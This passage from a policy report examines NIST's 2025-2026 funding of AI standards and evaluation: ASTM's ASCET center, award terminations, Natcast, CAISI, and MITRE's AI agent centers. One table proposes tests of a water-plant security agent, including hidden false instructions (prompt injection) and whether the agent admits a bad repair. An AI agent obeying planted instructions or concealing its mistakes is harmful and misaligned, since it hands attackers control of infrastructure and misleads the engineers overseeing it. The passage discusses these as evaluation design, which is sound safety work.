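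ASCET's funding is also small for a center that covers AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and semiconductors. If it split $3 million a year evenly, each field would get $750,000, while Carnegie Mellon's AIMSEC received $3 million a year for AI alone.

### Partners and lines of work

According to MeriTalk, ASTM's initial partners were the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the engineering societies ASME and IEEE, the Association for Advancing Automation, UL Standards and Engagement, CSA Group, Accuris and Nexight Group. Several of them also write standards, so ASTM is running the center partly with its competitors.

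ASCET has a management team, a steering committee and an advisory board. ASTM chose the first advisory board from industry, universities, standards bodies and government (ASTM International, 2025). The board first met in December 2025, almost a year after the center opened. The principal investigator, Mohsen Seifi, is an ASTM vice president. NIST promised to provide "technical expertise and leadership", but its most direct influence may have come before the award, when it could ask the winner to change its objectives or work plan.

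The center has four lines of work:

- It brings people together before formal standards work begins, partly to write "seed documents" that a committee could use as a starting point. It is also supposed to find out what smaller companies need and pass this on to the US groups that contribute to international standards.
- It trains people early or midway through their careers to take part in standards work, through workshops, boot camps and simulations. Executives get their own workshops.
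- It runs pilot projects with NIST to get a technology ready for standards, including research on how to measure it.
- It maintains an online hub with standards, roadmaps and other reference material.

The seed documents resemble NIST's zero drafts, except that ASTM organizes the work. The pilots should involve NIST most closely, because its scientists know how to check whether a measurement is any good.

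### What ASCET has produced

ASCET held its first workshop, an invitation-only event, on May 14 and 15, 2025, in Bethesda, Maryland. ASTM International (2025) counted nearly 200 participants. The proposed agenda, ASTM International's *U.S. Standardization Center of Excellence for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2025), began with a joint presentation by NIST and ASTM. Next, officials from NASA, the Energy Department and other agencies were to describe the standards they needed, and then industry speakers were to present. On the second day, five groups were to discuss which standards activities would do most for US leadership. ASTM published a report on the workshop that September.

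The next workshop, in November 2025, was about quantum technology. ASCET opened the first version of its information hub in January 2026. Pilots with NIST were still only an objective when ASTM International (2026) announced the hub.

ASCET's main AI product so far is an "environmental scan", published in March 2026, that surveys existing AI standards and the gaps between them. According to ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026), the gaps include bias in AI systems, the origin and history of data, and how people interpret and respond to AI outputs. ASCET recommended a faster approach to AI standards, priorities for each sector, and techniques for working out why a model produces a given output (interpretability). ASTM International (2026) also mentioned benchmarks for factuality and trustworthiness.

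Some of these subjects aren't ready for standards. In slides from that same month, NIST sorted AI topics by how soon a committee could usefully take them up. It listed terminology and testing methods as urgent and ready. Test datasets needed more scientific work, while interpretability and some questions about how people use AI to make decisions needed "significant foundational work". Standards experts at a workshop can agree that nobody knows how to measure whether an explanation helps users, but finding out takes experiments. Research like that at TRAILS, the institute led by the University of Maryland, will probably do more than workshops to fill that gap.

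ASTM said AI workshops and a roadmap would follow the scan. ASCET then published scans of its other three technologies, ending with semiconductors in July (ANSI's *Mapping the Semiconductors and Microelectronics Standards Landscape*, 2026). By early December, there was no public sign of the AI roadmap or of an AI pilot with NIST.

The workshop report records what people said they needed, the scan lists what exists and what is missing, and a roadmap would suggest what to work on first. These may all be useful to a committee, but none of them is a standard, so a company can't test its product against them and a customer can't sensibly require compliance with them.

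Two other ASTM projects are easy to mistake for ASCET's work. One is the Standards Acceleration Pilot Program, which chose 12 short research projects from more than 200 submissions in its first year. Walsh (2026), in *News from the ASTM Board of Directors*, describes the program as a reinvestment in ASTM's membership, so its projects aren't the pilots NIST is paying for.

The other is F50, a new ASTM committee on AI in manufacturing that can write standards. ASTM International (2026) announced the committee in April without mentioning ASCET or NIST funding. The two overlap a little, since Seifi was due to open F50's first workshop in June. Around then, F50 had 55 members and no standards, according to ASTM International's *Committee F50 on Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing Systems*. Participants at a planning meeting in March had prioritized terminology, a roadmap and a definition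 of critical requirements, so test methods may take a while.

### From a laboratory test to a standard

Suppose a university laboratory finds a good way to measure how often a factory robot's AI vision system fails to detect a partly hidden worker. The table shows roughly how the method could become a voluntary consensus standard at a body like ASTM.

| Step | What happens | How the cooperative agreement can help | Who decides |
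|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement method | The laboratory hides dummies behind pallets, runs the robot many times and counts the misses | A pilot with NIST could check whether other laboratories get similar results | The researchers |
| Preliminary draft | Someone turns the method into instructions, with fixed distances, lighting and numbers of trials | ASCET could hold a workshop and write a seed document | The people drafting it |
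| Committee | Robot makers, factory owners, researchers and officials argue about the draft and revise it | ASCET could train new participants and brief them on related standards | The committee's members |
| Ballot | Members vote, and objections can send the draft back | Very little, beyond better preparation | The voting members |
| Publication | The standards body publishes the document and later revises it | ASCET could list it in the hub | The standards body |
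| Adoption | A factory requires the test when it buys robots, or a regulator refers to it in a rule | ASCET could explain how to use it | Buyers, regulators and legislators |

NIST has no deciding vote on the committee, in the ballot or on publication. Its scientists can join the committee, bring data and try to persuade the other members, and they don't need the ASTM award to do so. Two NIST employees were on the program for F50's first workshop, one to speak about sharing data between AI systems.

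NIST can't use its yearly funding decision to bypass the ballot either. It could press ASCET to hold an AI workshop sooner or to drop a pilot that was going badly. But a robot maker's engineer on an ASTM committee doesn't work for ASCET and has no reason to change a vote because NIST is unhappy with the center. This independence is useful because companies are more likely to trust a test that the government couldn't impose on them, but it also means the committee could weaken an excellent draft that NIST had paid for.

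ASTM ballots can be slow even on routine subjects. The flooring committee started updating its terminology in December 2023 and put the update to a vote in 2024. ASTM International's *ASTM WK88914* (2023) lists the result as "Will Reballot Item", meaning the update needs another vote. Definitions for AI will probably need more than one vote too.

ASTM's ordinary committees have already produced some AI-related work. Hunt (2026), in *Standards for the AI Boom*, describes how members of the aviation committees wrote a technical report on the terms and requirements for autonomous aircraft. The report became the basis for a draft guide, which has passed its ballot. Another committee has published a specification for systems that use cameras and AI to detect drowning in home pools.

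NIST has less direct influence over international standards. Most of its own AI standards work goes through the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, where countries vote, so NIST must first persuade INCITS/AI, the US committee.

After publication, a federal agency that buys robots could require the test in its own contracts, but NIST can't make private factories do the same.

### Who benefits

NIST wants the center to bring in people who are usually missing from standards work, especially those at small and medium-sized companies. ACT | The App Association's *Technical Standards and Artificial Intelligence* argues that, where different products need to work together, standards "level the playing field". This gives small companies a good reason to want standards, but it doesn't show that they have much say in writing them.

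For small companies, travel and staff time are bigger obstacles to taking part in ASTM than fees. Individual membership costs $115, and anyone can attend F50's standards meetings for free, according to ASTM International's *AI in Manufacturing Systems Workshop* (2026). But F50's first workshop was in person only, at a Dallas hotel where discounted rooms cost $215 a night. A company with ten employees also loses a tenth of its staff while one of them is away. ASCET's training can teach that employee how a ballot works but doesn't make up for the lost working days.

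Large companies have much less trouble with this. The agenda for ASCET's first workshop listed speakers from Google, Amazon, Boeing, HP and NVIDIA, as well as some smaller organizations. Including the large companies makes sense because they build and use the technology, but Google and Amazon could easily have made their views on AI standards known without a federal award.

The concern about standards bodies seems stronger. The award pays ASTM to identify gaps in AI standards, and ASTM also gains when one of its committees fills a gap. It published the AI scan and announced its own AI committee within two months of each other. There is no evidence that ASTM slanted the scan, and partners such as IEEE would have reason to object if it did. Even so, NIST could ask the independent reviewers to check whether ASCET steers work toward ASTM when another body would be better suited to it.

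Partners also expect to benefit. ASME's *New Standardization Center of Excellence* promised ASME members "real-time access to the latest standards-related data" through the hub. NIST's terms say it expects the center's output to be open access, which reduces the risk that such material serves only members. NIST may also require ASTM to license its work openly, put it in the public domain or transfer the copyright to NIST.

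Those terms cover what ASCET produces under the award, but not every standard later developed from that work. ASTM sells its standards, so a free seed document could become a standard that companies have to buy. According to a notice on ASTM International's *Subcommittee F45.91 on Terminology*, ASTM also prohibits the use of AI on its standards and threatens to suspend the access of anyone who breaks this rule. A small AI company that bought a standard therefore couldn't use a model to check its product against the text.

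NIST's curriculum awards reach newcomers more directly. The 2025 round (NIST, *Standards Coordination Office Curricula Development Program*, 2025) offered up to eight awards of up to $100,000 each, or at most $800,000 in total. The money goes to universities rather than to a standards body. The awards won't help a company that needs to influence an AI standard next year, because the students have to graduate first.

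ASCET could do more for small companies by paying for their time. This wouldn't need a new program, because NIST's funding notice let applicants budget for participants' stipends, travel and registration fees. NIST also requires public annual reports on the center's performance. If these included the number of small companies that later joined a committee, as well as workshop attendance, NIST could judge much better whether to fund the later years.

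## Terminations and closer political control of awards, 2025 to 2026

NIST will decide on the third year of ASTM's center under different rules than when it chose ASTM. In August 2025, President Trump told agencies to have political appointees review their awards and to reserve the right to end awards at any time. The Commerce Department has since canceled several large research awards, and officials at NIST's AI center have reportedly begun answering to the White House.

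### The August 2025 order

Trump signed the executive order "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking" on August 7, 2025. It covers discretionary awards, in which an agency chooses the recipient, so it applies to most research cooperative agreements as well as grants.

The order requires each agency head to name a senior appointee to oversee reviews of new funding notices and awards. Scientists can still score applications, but their advice isn't binding, and appointees must not "routinely defer" to it. Where applicable, an award must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". The order also rules out funding for several kinds of work, including initiatives that "promote anti-American values", which is open to broad interpretation.

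For AI research, the effect depends heavily on the subject. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more AI evaluations, so a test of whether models help people make biological weapons fits the president's priorities fairly well. The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. A university that wanted to study AI-generated misinformation would therefore have a much harder time winning an award, even if reviewers ranked its application first.

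The order also requires agencies to add a "termination for convenience" clause to new discretionary awards and, as far as the law allows, to existing ones. The clause lets the government end an agreement without showing that the recipient did anything wrong. It is standard in procurement contracts, where the government normally pays for finished work and the reasonable cost of stopping. Recipients must also explain in writing why they need each payment they draw.

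### What has changed in NIST's terms

The Commerce Department's 2026 template for NIST funding notices lets NIST terminate an award if it decides that the award no longer fits its priorities or the department's. This power is narrower than termination for convenience, which requires no such decision. The proposed rewrite of the Uniform Guidance, which Congress has blocked for now, would remove most of that difference.

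The template also carries out a January 2025 order on diversity programs. A recipient must certify that it runs no diversity programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law, and must agree that its compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. Under the False Claims Act, a recipient that knowingly makes a false certification can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties.

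According to NIST, a recipient that believes any of its work may be inconsistent with these terms must immediately stop that work and ask the grants officer whether it can continue. For example, a team might want equal numbers of graders from several racial groups, to see whether the groups judge an AI system's answers differently. The design is probably legal, but a cautious university might still stop the study and wait for an answer, so NIST would have affected research it never rejected.

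### Whether changed priorities are a good enough reason

In 2025, agencies ended many awards under section 200.340(a)(4) of the Uniform Guidance, which covers awards that no longer serve agency priorities. The law firm McDermott's *The Trump administration's new EO on Federal grantmaking* argues that agencies treated this provision as a general right to terminate for convenience, even though its text sets at least three limits.

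The award's own terms must provide for this kind of termination, and a general reference to the Uniform Guidance arguably doesn't do that. NIST's template cites the exact paragraph, so a recipient of a new NIST award would have more trouble making this argument than one whose award only mentions part 200. The termination must also be "authorized by law", which could protect a project that Congress specifically told the agency to fund. The agency must also determine that the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities".

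Most of the disagreement is over the phrase "agency priorities." Recipients say it refers to the priorities the agency had when it made the award. When OMB added this ground for termination in 2020, its examples were awards that new evidence had shown to be ineffective or unlikely to work. A change of president is not evidence of either. The government reads the phrase as referring to the agency's current priorities. The words "no longer" fit both readings, since both the project and the priorities can change.

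*Grant Slam* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the administration effectively conceded that most existing awards didn't allow termination for convenience when it ordered agencies to add it. This is a good point, but the order also asked OMB to "clarify" that such terminations are allowed, so the government can say that it was only making an existing power explicit.

### Why the choice of court matters

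Even a recipient with a strong case has to find a court that can grant the remedy it needs. Federal district courts can set aside an unlawful agency decision and order the agency to follow the law, sometimes within days. The Court of Federal Claims can award damages on claims under government contracts, but it generally can't order an agency to restart a project or strike down the policy behind a termination.

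In April 2025, the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 in *Department of Education v. California* to let the department stop paying teacher-training grants it had canceled. Eight states had sued over the cancellations, and a district judge had ordered the department to keep paying. The majority thought the states were probably trying to enforce an agreement to pay money, which is a matter for the Court of Federal Claims. It added that the states could recover the money later if they won, while the government might never get back what it paid.

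The Supreme Court issued a split decision in *NIH v. American Public Health Association* in August 2025. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued internal guidance against funding certain subjects, such as diversity and gender identity, and then ended grants worth about $783 million. A district judge ruled against both the guidance and the terminations. The Supreme Court let the terminations stand for the time being but left the ruling against the guidance in place. Both votes were five to four, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett was the only justice in both majorities. A recipient may therefore have to challenge the policy in one court and seek its money in another.

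Both were emergency orders, made before the cases were finally decided, but lower courts have had to follow them. In September 2025, a district judge in Boston ruled for Harvard University over more than $2 billion in research funding. She held that she could hear Harvard's claim that the government was punishing it for protected speech, but not its claim that the terminations were arbitrary. The government appealed.

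Cooperative agreements raise a further problem because the Court of Federal Claims requires a contract, in which each side must give the other something. A cooperative agreement, by definition, isn't mainly for the government's direct benefit. In *St. Bernard Parish Government v. United States* (2017), a judge of that court dismissed a claim under a cooperative agreement partly for this reason. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019 on a different ground, which left the question open. The 1977 law's distinction between buying and assisting could therefore leave a recipient with no court that can award it money.

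In the earlier $5 million example, NIST might have responded to the psychologists' paper by ending the award in the third year, citing new priorities. If the nonprofit had emails or other evidence of the real reason, it could claim retaliation for speech in a district court. Without that evidence, it would probably have to ask the Court of Federal Claims for money. It might win two years later, after its programmers had found other jobs and developers had replaced the models it was testing. The psychologists would be even worse off, because their agreement is with the nonprofit, not NIST.

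### Natcast

The largest research award that the Commerce Department has canceled went to Natcast, a nonprofit that ran a computer chip consortium. The agreement limited the government's right to terminate it, but the department avoided those limits by declaring the whole agreement invalid.

The award was probably not a cooperative agreement. The Department of Commerce called it only a "long-term agreement" when announcing it in January 2025, and the law behind it allowed contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and other transactions. Its unusual payment and termination terms look most like those of an other transaction. NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025), the solicitation that replaced the award, also uses that instrument. The case is still useful here because NIST made the award and because its purpose, like that of many cooperative agreements, was to have an outside body do long-term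 research for the public.

Congress told the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center, run as a consortium of government and industry. In 2023, the department decided that a new, independent nonprofit should operate it. According to NIST's *NSTC Consortium Agreement*, the department picked a committee of private citizens, which chose the nonprofit's board members. The board members incorporated the nonprofit as Natcast and signed a first agreement with the department that fall.

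On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump took office, the department and Natcast signed a ten-year agreement. Natcast could receive up to $6.3 billion under it, on top of $1.1 billion for work on chip packaging. The department had to pay each year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones, and it could end the agreement only for certain reasons and through set procedures.

On August 25, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Natcast's chief executive that the agreement had never been valid. Lutnick (2025) relied on the Government Corporation Control Act, which requires an agency to get specific permission from Congress before establishing a corporation that acts as an agency. He argued that if the department had no power to create Natcast, it had no power to sign the agreement, and so the limits on termination didn't matter.

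The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel explained in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) that an agency may encourage people to form a corporation but may not exert "undue control" over how they do it. Commerce had given the trustees a 249-page guidebook with ready-made bylaws, policies and tax forms, and they adopted much of it. One trustee had helped plan the center as a political appointee at Commerce and then signed the incorporation papers.

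Those facts make the legal argument stronger than Lutnick's complaint that Natcast was a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists. But the executive branch's own lawyers wrote the opinion, and their office had earlier told Commerce informally that the plan was lawful, though it warned that the question was close. The lawyers gave little weight to Natcast's reliance on the agreement, partly because Natcast had drawn only about $50 million.

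Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, interviewed five people who had served on Natcast's board or overseen it for the government. They said delays began as soon as the administration changed, because Commerce leaders didn't approve Natcast's research agenda, new awards or plans for its three main facilities. A former adviser said Natcast was made independent to protect long-term research from yearly changes in government funding. Officials in both administrations had thought Commerce had too little control over Natcast, while a former board member thought it had too much, since it could veto any of Natcast's programs.

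That veto makes it harder to call Natcast unaccountable. It also shows a risk for cooperative agreements, because each approval that an agency writes into an award lets the next administration stop the work by doing nothing. An approval step between phases is fair to recipients only if the agency must respond by a deadline.

Natcast laid off all its employees and stopped operating in September 2025. Its partners also lost their funding, including a New York nonprofit with an $825 million subaward for a research facility. The department had not yet paid most of the $7.4 billion, so the amount it "clawed back" was far smaller. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), it reclaimed most of what it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for shutdown costs such as leases.

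GAO also found that Commerce lost at least two years of planning because of the change. Commerce officials told GAO that they had changed their approach to match the administration's priorities, which suggests that the legal problem wasn't their only reason. In April 2026, Commerce issued a charter under which it will run the center itself. A month later, it had not contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or NSF, all of which the charter lists as members.

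Under the new solicitation, companies may have to give the government equity or a share of their revenue. Commerce has awarded $900 million to three companies that are giving it equity. These terms may earn money for taxpayers, but an investor has little reason to fund a test method that everyone can use for free.

Commerce ended other awards without saying that they were illegal. In December 2025, it terminated for convenience a $285 million award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a nonprofit, because the project didn't fit the administration's priorities. In a separate packaging program, it stopped paying one recipient, which kept completing milestones from May 2025 until it gave up in February 2026. Five months later, Commerce was still deciding what to do with the award, which left the recipient without a termination letter to challenge.

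The argument against Natcast wouldn't apply to ASTM, Carnegie Mellon or the University of Maryland, because all three existed long before NIST funded them. It would matter a lot if NIST tried to set up a new nonprofit to test AI models, because NIST would need specific permission from Congress or have to let the founders write their own bylaws.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

NIST's own AI center has also changed with the administration. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to develop safety tests and standards, including ways to identify AI-generated content. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he said that officials had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations".

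The center, now called CAISI, still evaluates AI models, but NIST tells it to focus on "demonstrable risks". NIST's examples, which aren't exhaustive, don't include deception by AI systems or loss of human control. CAISI also looks for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence in foreign AI systems, and its 2026 assessments included one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Its other duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

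These duties can conflict. If CAISI found a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign regulator could use the finding to justify the kind of rule that CAISI is supposed to oppose.

In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISSI.

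The Associated Press (AP) followed on November 8 with a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office under an informal arrangement. The Information had cited a White House official and a senior Commerce official, so the two accounts seem to rest on different sources, which makes the basic claim more credible.

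The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI. Its statement neither confirmed nor denied the new arrangement, but said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

AP also described CAISSI as a weak institution. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and less than a sixth of what Commerce lost on Natcast's closing costs. In April, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been filling in. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. Later in November, NIST released its draft guide to measuring uplift, which explains how to run tests but doesn't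 report any model's results.

### Who should direct publicly funded evaluations

Supporters of closer political control can point to Natcast's origins. An outgoing administration tried to commit $7.4 billion for a decade, under terms that its elected successor could hardly change. Voters can remove a president who spends research money badly, but not a peer reviewer or a nonprofit trustee. Some people also think that being closer to Trump would give CAISI more prominence and perhaps a bigger budget. This is plausible, since CAISI's warnings about dangerous models are of little use if nobody in the White House reads them.

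Critics worry that officials will soften or hide findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a CAISSI result, but the center no longer publishes its model reports, so outsiders would struggle to notice a change.

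Elected officials have a good claim to decide whether the government studies chemical weapons or misinformation first, but a much weaker claim to decide whether the public learns that a popular model failed the test. Ending an award halfway through makes these two decisions hard to tell apart, because an official can use a change in priorities to suppress an unwelcome result.

A cooperative agreement gives evaluators some protection that CAISI's own staff lack, because the recipient can usually publish without NIST's permission. Closer White House supervision could still affect the project if CAISI's scientists were helping to design the tests, or when the next year's funding was due. NIST could reduce that risk by funding the whole project at the start, as it did at Carnegie Mellon, and by writing a publication date into the award before anyone knows the results.

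## NIST's MITRE centers and the turn toward AI adoption, 2025 to 2026

On December 22, 2025, NIST announced $20 million for two centers run by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies. The centers will develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. One center aims to raise the output of American factories, and the other will defend power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Four months earlier, President Trump had told agencies to fund work that advances his priorities, and the award fits them closely.

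### What kind of award it is

NIST called the arrangement an "award" and a "new agreement", but neither NIST nor MITRE (2025) named the legal instrument. USAspending, the government's public database of awards, separates contracts from cooperative agreements, so an entry there would identify the instrument.

MITRE already does similar work for NIST under a contract. Since 2014 it has run the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, a federally funded research and development center. Outside organizations run these centers for the government under long-term contracts and must avoid bias toward any company or product. NIST can order up to $5 billion of work from MITRE over 25 years, one task at a time. The first three tasks came to about $29 million. MITRE (2024) announced a renewal through 2029.

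NIST could therefore have ordered the two AI centers as another task, which would make them a purchase. But MITRE can hold other kinds of awards, just as a university with a defense contract can also receive a grant. The 1977 law classifies each relationship by its purpose, whatever else the two sides have signed. Both organizations linked the new centers to MITRE's experience with FFRDCs, which explains why NIST chose MITRE but doesn't show which kind of award it used.

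The stated purpose, to help American companies make products and protect essential services, sounds more like assistance. CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* quotes Brian Abe, who manages MITRE's cybersecurity division, promising "a true collaboration between NIST and MITRE". Public benefit and close joint work would normally mean a cooperative agreement, but press releases tend to stress both whatever the instrument, so this is weak evidence.

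The type of funding agreement matters to anyone who might use the results, because NIST could restrict publication under a contract but usually not under a cooperative agreement. A water utility deciding whether to trust one of MITRE's agents, for example, would want to know if MITRE is free to report the agent's failures.

### Drones and intruders

In August 2026, NIST said that the manufacturing center combines AI agents with robots that people supervise, and that it has started a project on drones for civilian and military use. The goal is to increase production capacity tenfold in two years.

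NIST did not name a factory or give a starting figure. Raising a pilot line's output from 10 drones a week to 100 would be much easier than raising the whole industry's output tenfold. It would also be hard to tell how much the AI contributed, since a factory can make more drones by buying machines or adding a night shift. A fair test would compare a line that uses AI agents with a similar line that got the same funding but no agents.

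The cybersecurity center is developing agents that detect intrusions and repair the damage very quickly. For example, an agent might notice a strange login at a power company, classify it as an attack, block the account and restore the files the intruder changed. MITRE also wants to predict failures and search large amounts of data for new risks. NIST's list of systems to protect includes telecommunications networks, financial platforms and healthcare.

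NIST describes both efforts as "two-year sprints". Abe had earlier spoken of an exponential effect on manufacturing and cybersecurity within three years.

Little is public about who oversees the work. MITRE operates the centers with help from NIST's experts, but the announcements mention no board, advisory committee or review schedule. ASTM's center has a steering committee and an advisory board. Abe said industry partners would take part, but NIST named none in August. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told CyberScoop that technologists often build such centers for other technologists and leave out the people who run power grids and water systems. His concern is reasonable, because those people know which machines an agent can safely switch off.

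NIST reported no results in August either. That isn't surprising after eight months, but a two-year project has little time to recruit a utility, connect an agent to its network and measure what happens.

### Using AI and testing AI

NIST promised that the centers would develop "technology evaluations" to help protect US dominance in AI, counter adversaries' use of AI and reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI. A spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that NIST and MITRE would focus on joint development and pilot tests to help companies make "smart choices about AI implementation". Neither statement specifies how much of the $20 million will pay for evaluations.

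It is easy to confuse using AI to improve security with checking whether the AI is secure. Suppose MITRE builds an agent to guard a water plant. It could run several quite different tests:

| Test | What the testers learn |
|---|---|
| Experts attack a copy of the plant's network while the agent defends it | Whether the agent makes the plant more secure |
| Experts hide false instructions in a file that the agent reads | Whether an attacker can take control of the agent |
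| The agent watches a normal network for a month | How often it interrupts the plant for no reason |
| The agent makes a bad repair and then reports to the engineers | Whether it admits the mistake |

MITRE needs the first test to show that its product works. The other three are closer to AI safety research, and a team in a hurry could skip them and still give an impressive demonstration.

MITRE has tools suited to more than the first test. Its ATT&CK framework catalogs the methods hackers use against ordinary computer networks, and its CALDERA software imitates such attacks automatically. ATLAS, a similar catalog of attacks on AI systems, would help with the second test. MITRE plans to use all three, along with its AI laboratory.

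A security agent needs permission to change a plant's systems to repair them, and an attacker who fooled the agent would gain the same permission. The risk grows when the agent works faster, because people have less time to review what it does. NIST described the manufacturing robots as having a "human in the loop" but didn't use the phrase for the cybersecurity agents. One compromise would be to let an agent block a suspicious login by itself but require it to ask an engineer before stopping a pump.

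Ordinary mistakes may be just as serious, since even a very accurate agent will make many of them if it judges a million network events a day. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Cybersecurity Dive that critical infrastructure relies on fallible operators running machines that people expect to be infallible. AI agents are less reliable than those machines, and they don't always fail in the ways people do. Lohn thinks engineers need to learn to design systems and standards around such failures. Nick Reese, whose company Optica Labs stress-tests AI, said that most current tests measure a model's performance and too few assess safety and assurance. Reese has a commercial interest in more testing, but the four tests above suggest that he is right to distinguish performance from safety.

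More of the centers' work could arguably count as safety research. Hackers already use AI, so a tool that stops them reduces the harm AI does. Pilot tests in real factories and utilities could also reveal failures that laboratory tests miss. This argument is fairly strong for the cybersecurity center, if MITRE records and publishes the failures. It is much weaker for drones, because making ten times as many wouldn't show whether the AI system running the factory was safe.

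The safety work could still be large by NIST's standards. If MITRE spent only a tenth of the award on the last three tests, that $2 million would exceed the combined total of the twelve measurement awards NIST's Information Technology Laboratory made in fiscal year 2024.

### The manufacturing institute and money from industry

NIST also planned a much larger center for AI in factories. NIST's *FY2024 Manufacturing USA Institute* (2024) offered up to $70 million over five years for an institute that would use AI to help manufacturers cope with unexpected events, such as a supplier shutting down. The winner would have to raise at least as much from non-federal sources. NIST planned to fund the institute through an "other transaction" agreement, though the notice has a section on the agency's "substantial involvement". FFRDCs could not apply.

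The institute is behind schedule. NIST expected to make the award around April 15, 2025. In December 2025, when it announced the MITRE centers, it still planned to name the winner "in the coming months". Manufacturing USA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in March, counted only one institute sponsored by the Commerce Department, the existing one for biopharmaceuticals. In April, NIST told Congress that there should be two by the end of September. It is unclear whether NIST met that date.

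The matching requirement looks achievable. In fiscal year 2023, the network's 17 institutes brought in about $2.40 for every dollar of their basic federal funding, although some of the extra money was also federal. But companies that pay half the cost will expect projects they can use, and they have less reason to pay for tests that might show their new AI system makes a factory less reliable. If NIST wants such tests, it should probably require them in the award and pay for them from its own half.

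NIST and MITRE haven't announced any matching money for the two existing centers. In August, NIST used a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department's Office of Science to link both centers to the Genesis Mission, a White House program that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that 11 partners had promised $2.4 billion to the program's consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The total is 120 times the MITRE award, but it goes to the consortium, not to MITRE's centers. Because it consists of AI tools and computing credits, it also can't be used to pay staff, such as a water engineer to check an agent's work.

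### What NIST has to spend

Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal year 2026, including up to $10 million to expand CAISI's work. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes both amounts from the statement that accompanied the spending law.

The agency's own figures are slightly higher. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million for AI in 2026 and an existing base of $11 million for the center. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) also gives $56 million for AI. That amount is about 3 percent of NIST's $1.85 billion for the year. Congress gave NIST $663 million, nearly twelve times the AI amount, for one-time projects that lawmakers had chosen.

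| Award or budget | Federal money | Term | Average per year | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI work | $56 million | Fiscal year 2026 | $56 million | Appropriation |
| CAISSI, part of the line above | $10 million to $11 million | Fiscal year 2026 | $10 million to $11 million | Appropriation |
| MITRE centers | $20 million | Not stated; the projects last two years | $10 million if spent in two years | Not stated |
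| TRAILS, with NSF | $20 million | Five years | $4 million | Cooperative agreement |
| ASTM's center | $15 million | Five years | $3 million | Cooperative agreement |
| AIMSEC at Carnegie Mellon | $6 million | Two years | $3 million | Grant |
| AI manufacturing institute | Up to $70 million | Five years | Up to $14 million | Other transaction planned |

These amounts don't all come from NIST's AI budget. NSF pays for part of TRAILS, ASTM's center covers three other technologies, and the manufacturing institute has a separate budget. The table still roughly shows what NIST now emphasizes. The MITRE centers may spend about as much each year as CAISSI does, and more than three times as much as AIMSEC did.

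NIST said it would use "existing resources" for the centers, which may have included money left over from fiscal year 2025. That year it committed $38.2 million of the $51 million that Congress provided for AI. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation.

For 2027, the administration asked Congress to cut NIST's total budget by more than half, to $853.9 million, but to raise its AI funding to $73 million. CAISI would get $27 million of this, including a $16 million increase. Of the increase, $11 million would go to rapid tests of American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million to research and published evaluations of leading models. NIST expected to publish eight reports on such models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. The increase amounts to $4 million per additional report, though it would also pay for tests that stay secret.

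Very little of the increase would go to outside researchers through cooperative agreements. NIST planned to spend about $5.1 million of it on staff pay and benefits and $3 million on research and development contracts. Only $829,000 was for "grants, subsidies and contributions", the budget category that includes cooperative agreements.

The request also describes a new policy that would bar recipients from using federal money to publish research results unless a statute requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. A university could still put its findings online for free or pay a journal's fees with other money. But a team that wanted to use the award to pay for publishing an evaluation would need permission from an official who might dislike the result.

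## Competing proposals in 2026 for paying AI evaluators

A cooperative agreement works well for developing a test that anyone can use, but most of the 2026 debate over paying AI evaluators was about judging particular models, often just before their release. Under the 1977 law, an agency that wants such a judgment for its own use must use a contract. If a bad result could keep a model off the market, the evaluation becomes regulation, and Congress would have to authorize it.

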